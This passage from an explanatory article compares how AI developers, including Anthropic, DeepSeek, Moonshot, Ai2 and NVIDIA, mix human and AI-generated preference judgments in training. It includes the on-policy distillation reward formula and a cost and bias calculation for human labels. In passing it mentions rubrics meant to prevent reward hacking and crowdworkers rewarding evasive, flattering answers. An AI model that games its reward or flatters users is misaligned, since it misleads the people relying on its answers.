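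The "expert" was a stronger Claude model used in place of a person. The figures therefore show how much can be done with a limited number of one model's judgments, and real experts may be less consistent or notice different faults. Still, the experiment suggests a use for human judgment other than the many quick comparisons typical of RLHF. When Ye and Benton relied on grading instructions, they used most of the expert's judgments to choose between versions of the judge and to check whether training had gone too far. These checks are, strictly speaking, evaluation, but they affected the finished model by determining when training stopped.

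### Open models

Developers who release their models' parameters often publish more about training than Anthropic or OpenAI do. DeepSeek said in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 that it used the model's own votes on open-ended questions as feedback, which it called a Constitutional AI approach. It also trained a preference model but did not say who had labeled the data. In the supervised stage, people checked answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had written for creative writing, role-play and simple questions. A year later, for DeepSeek-V3.2, it used a model to score general tasks with a rubric for each prompt.

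Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a similar system. The model compares pairs of its own responses using a few general rubrics, others designed to prevent reward hacking, and some that the company's data team wrote for particular situations. The developers first trained the model to judge responses using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. They then kept updating its judgment using tasks with checkable answers, so that it would also improve on subjective ones. Some of the initial data probably came from human comparisons, though public preference datasets can also contain AI labels.

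In late 2025, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think with DPO on preference pairs that it built without a labeler. It took the preferred answers from Qwen3 32B, an assistant made by Alibaba, and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer would usually be better. Alibaba reports that it used a reward model based on human preference data to train its largest Qwen3 models, including the 32B. Olmo 3 Think could therefore have inherited preferences from Alibaba's human data, even though Ai2 collected no human comparisons for this stage.

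NVIDIA is more open about its use of human annotators. For Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, it used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half of them demonstrations and half rated responses. Models generated more than 98% of the data for supervised and preference training. Lambert writes that NVIDIA's later models, including Nemotron Nano 3, also used a mix of model feedback and human preference data from Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. A small share of human data can have a large effect because a reward model trained on 10,000 human ratings can score any number of responses.

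| System | Judgments of responses used in training | Human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, 2026 | People's choices and Claude's rankings | Yes, in an undisclosed amount |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | AI-graded rules and a preference model | Yes, for helpfulness |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Its own votes and a preference model | Unclear |
| Kimi K2 | Its own comparisons using rubrics | Probably, in the data that taught it to judge |
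| Olmo 3 Think | An assumption that the larger model's answer is better | None collected, but used in training the larger model |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Scores from a reward model | About 10,000 rated examples |

Some newer models learn from teachers without any comparisons. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes a response and a teacher model evaluates every token, a word or part of a word. In one common version, the reward for token $a_t$, given the prompt and the response so far ($s_t$), is

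$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $\pi_\theta$ is the student's. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the student becomes more likely to use that word.

According to Lambert, the developers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash trained several specialist models and then used them to teach one final model. With this method, a developer could train only one of the teachers on human comparisons, and the final model would learn the resulting preferences word by word. Someone who looked for human comparisons only in the last stage of training would then underestimate how much the final model depends on them.

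### What human comparisons are worth

Lambert thinks AI feedback will never fully replace human data. In 2023, he argued in Interconnects that more developers should try RLAIF, partly because human data was hard to buy. Suppliers charged a lot, could rarely meet demand, and would only talk to buyers with some standing. He still advises beginners to try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually.

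Cost explains the advice to beginners. Anthropic's first constitutional system used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. At the prices Lambert gives for 2026, that many human comparisons would cost about $135,000 at $1 each or $1.35 million at $10 each, while a capable model could label the same set for less than $1,400. That difference determines whether a university group can run the experiment. It matters much less to a company that spends billions on computing, so large laboratories could keep buying human comparisons even if the benefit were small.

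His other reason is that AI labels, though less noisy than human ones, are more biased. A small calculation shows how few human comparisons a developer needs to detect such a bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer detailed answers to short ones, but an AI labeler's judgments put the figure at 70%. The AI estimate stays ten points too high however many labels the developer buys. The typical error of an estimate from $n$ independent human choices is

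$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

which is about ten points for 25 choices and five points for 100. A hundred human comparisons would therefore be enough to make the labeler's bias fairly visible, for a few hundred dollars. Training a preference model takes far more, because it must learn about thousands of different situations. This favours using AI for most of the labels and people to check them, although the calculation assumes that the people are themselves unbiased, and crowdworkers have rewarded evasive and flattering answers.

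Academic experiments mostly support heavy use of AI labels. Lee and colleagues found them about as good as human labels for summarisation and helpful dialogue, and many open developers have had good results with them. But Lambert notes that much of the early evidence came from chat tasks alone. In later studies that included harder tasks, such as reasoning, researchers got the best results by sending difficult examples to people and the rest to a model. Lambert knows of no study of the best balance between human and AI labels across a broad range of skills.

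Lambert reports that companies across the industry treat their human preference data as a major technical advantage. This is the strongest argument that they use human comparisons for more than habit, since they can measure the effect of removing them and have a commercial reason to do so. But the evidence is indirect, since a company might keep the comparisons because its preference models already depend on them, or because dropping them would be risky and bring little gain. Lambert suggests that human data may give developers finer control over a product's behaviour or personality, but adds that nobody has studied this.

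Spending on human data does not show how much of that data consists of comparisons, because companies can also pay people to write rubrics, demonstrations and test questions, and to attack models before release. To learn whether it needs human comparisons or uses them out of habit, a laboratory would have to train two versions of a current assistant, one with its human comparisons and one with AI labels instead, and have people judge both. Anthropic and OpenAI could run that test, but neither has published one for its current models.
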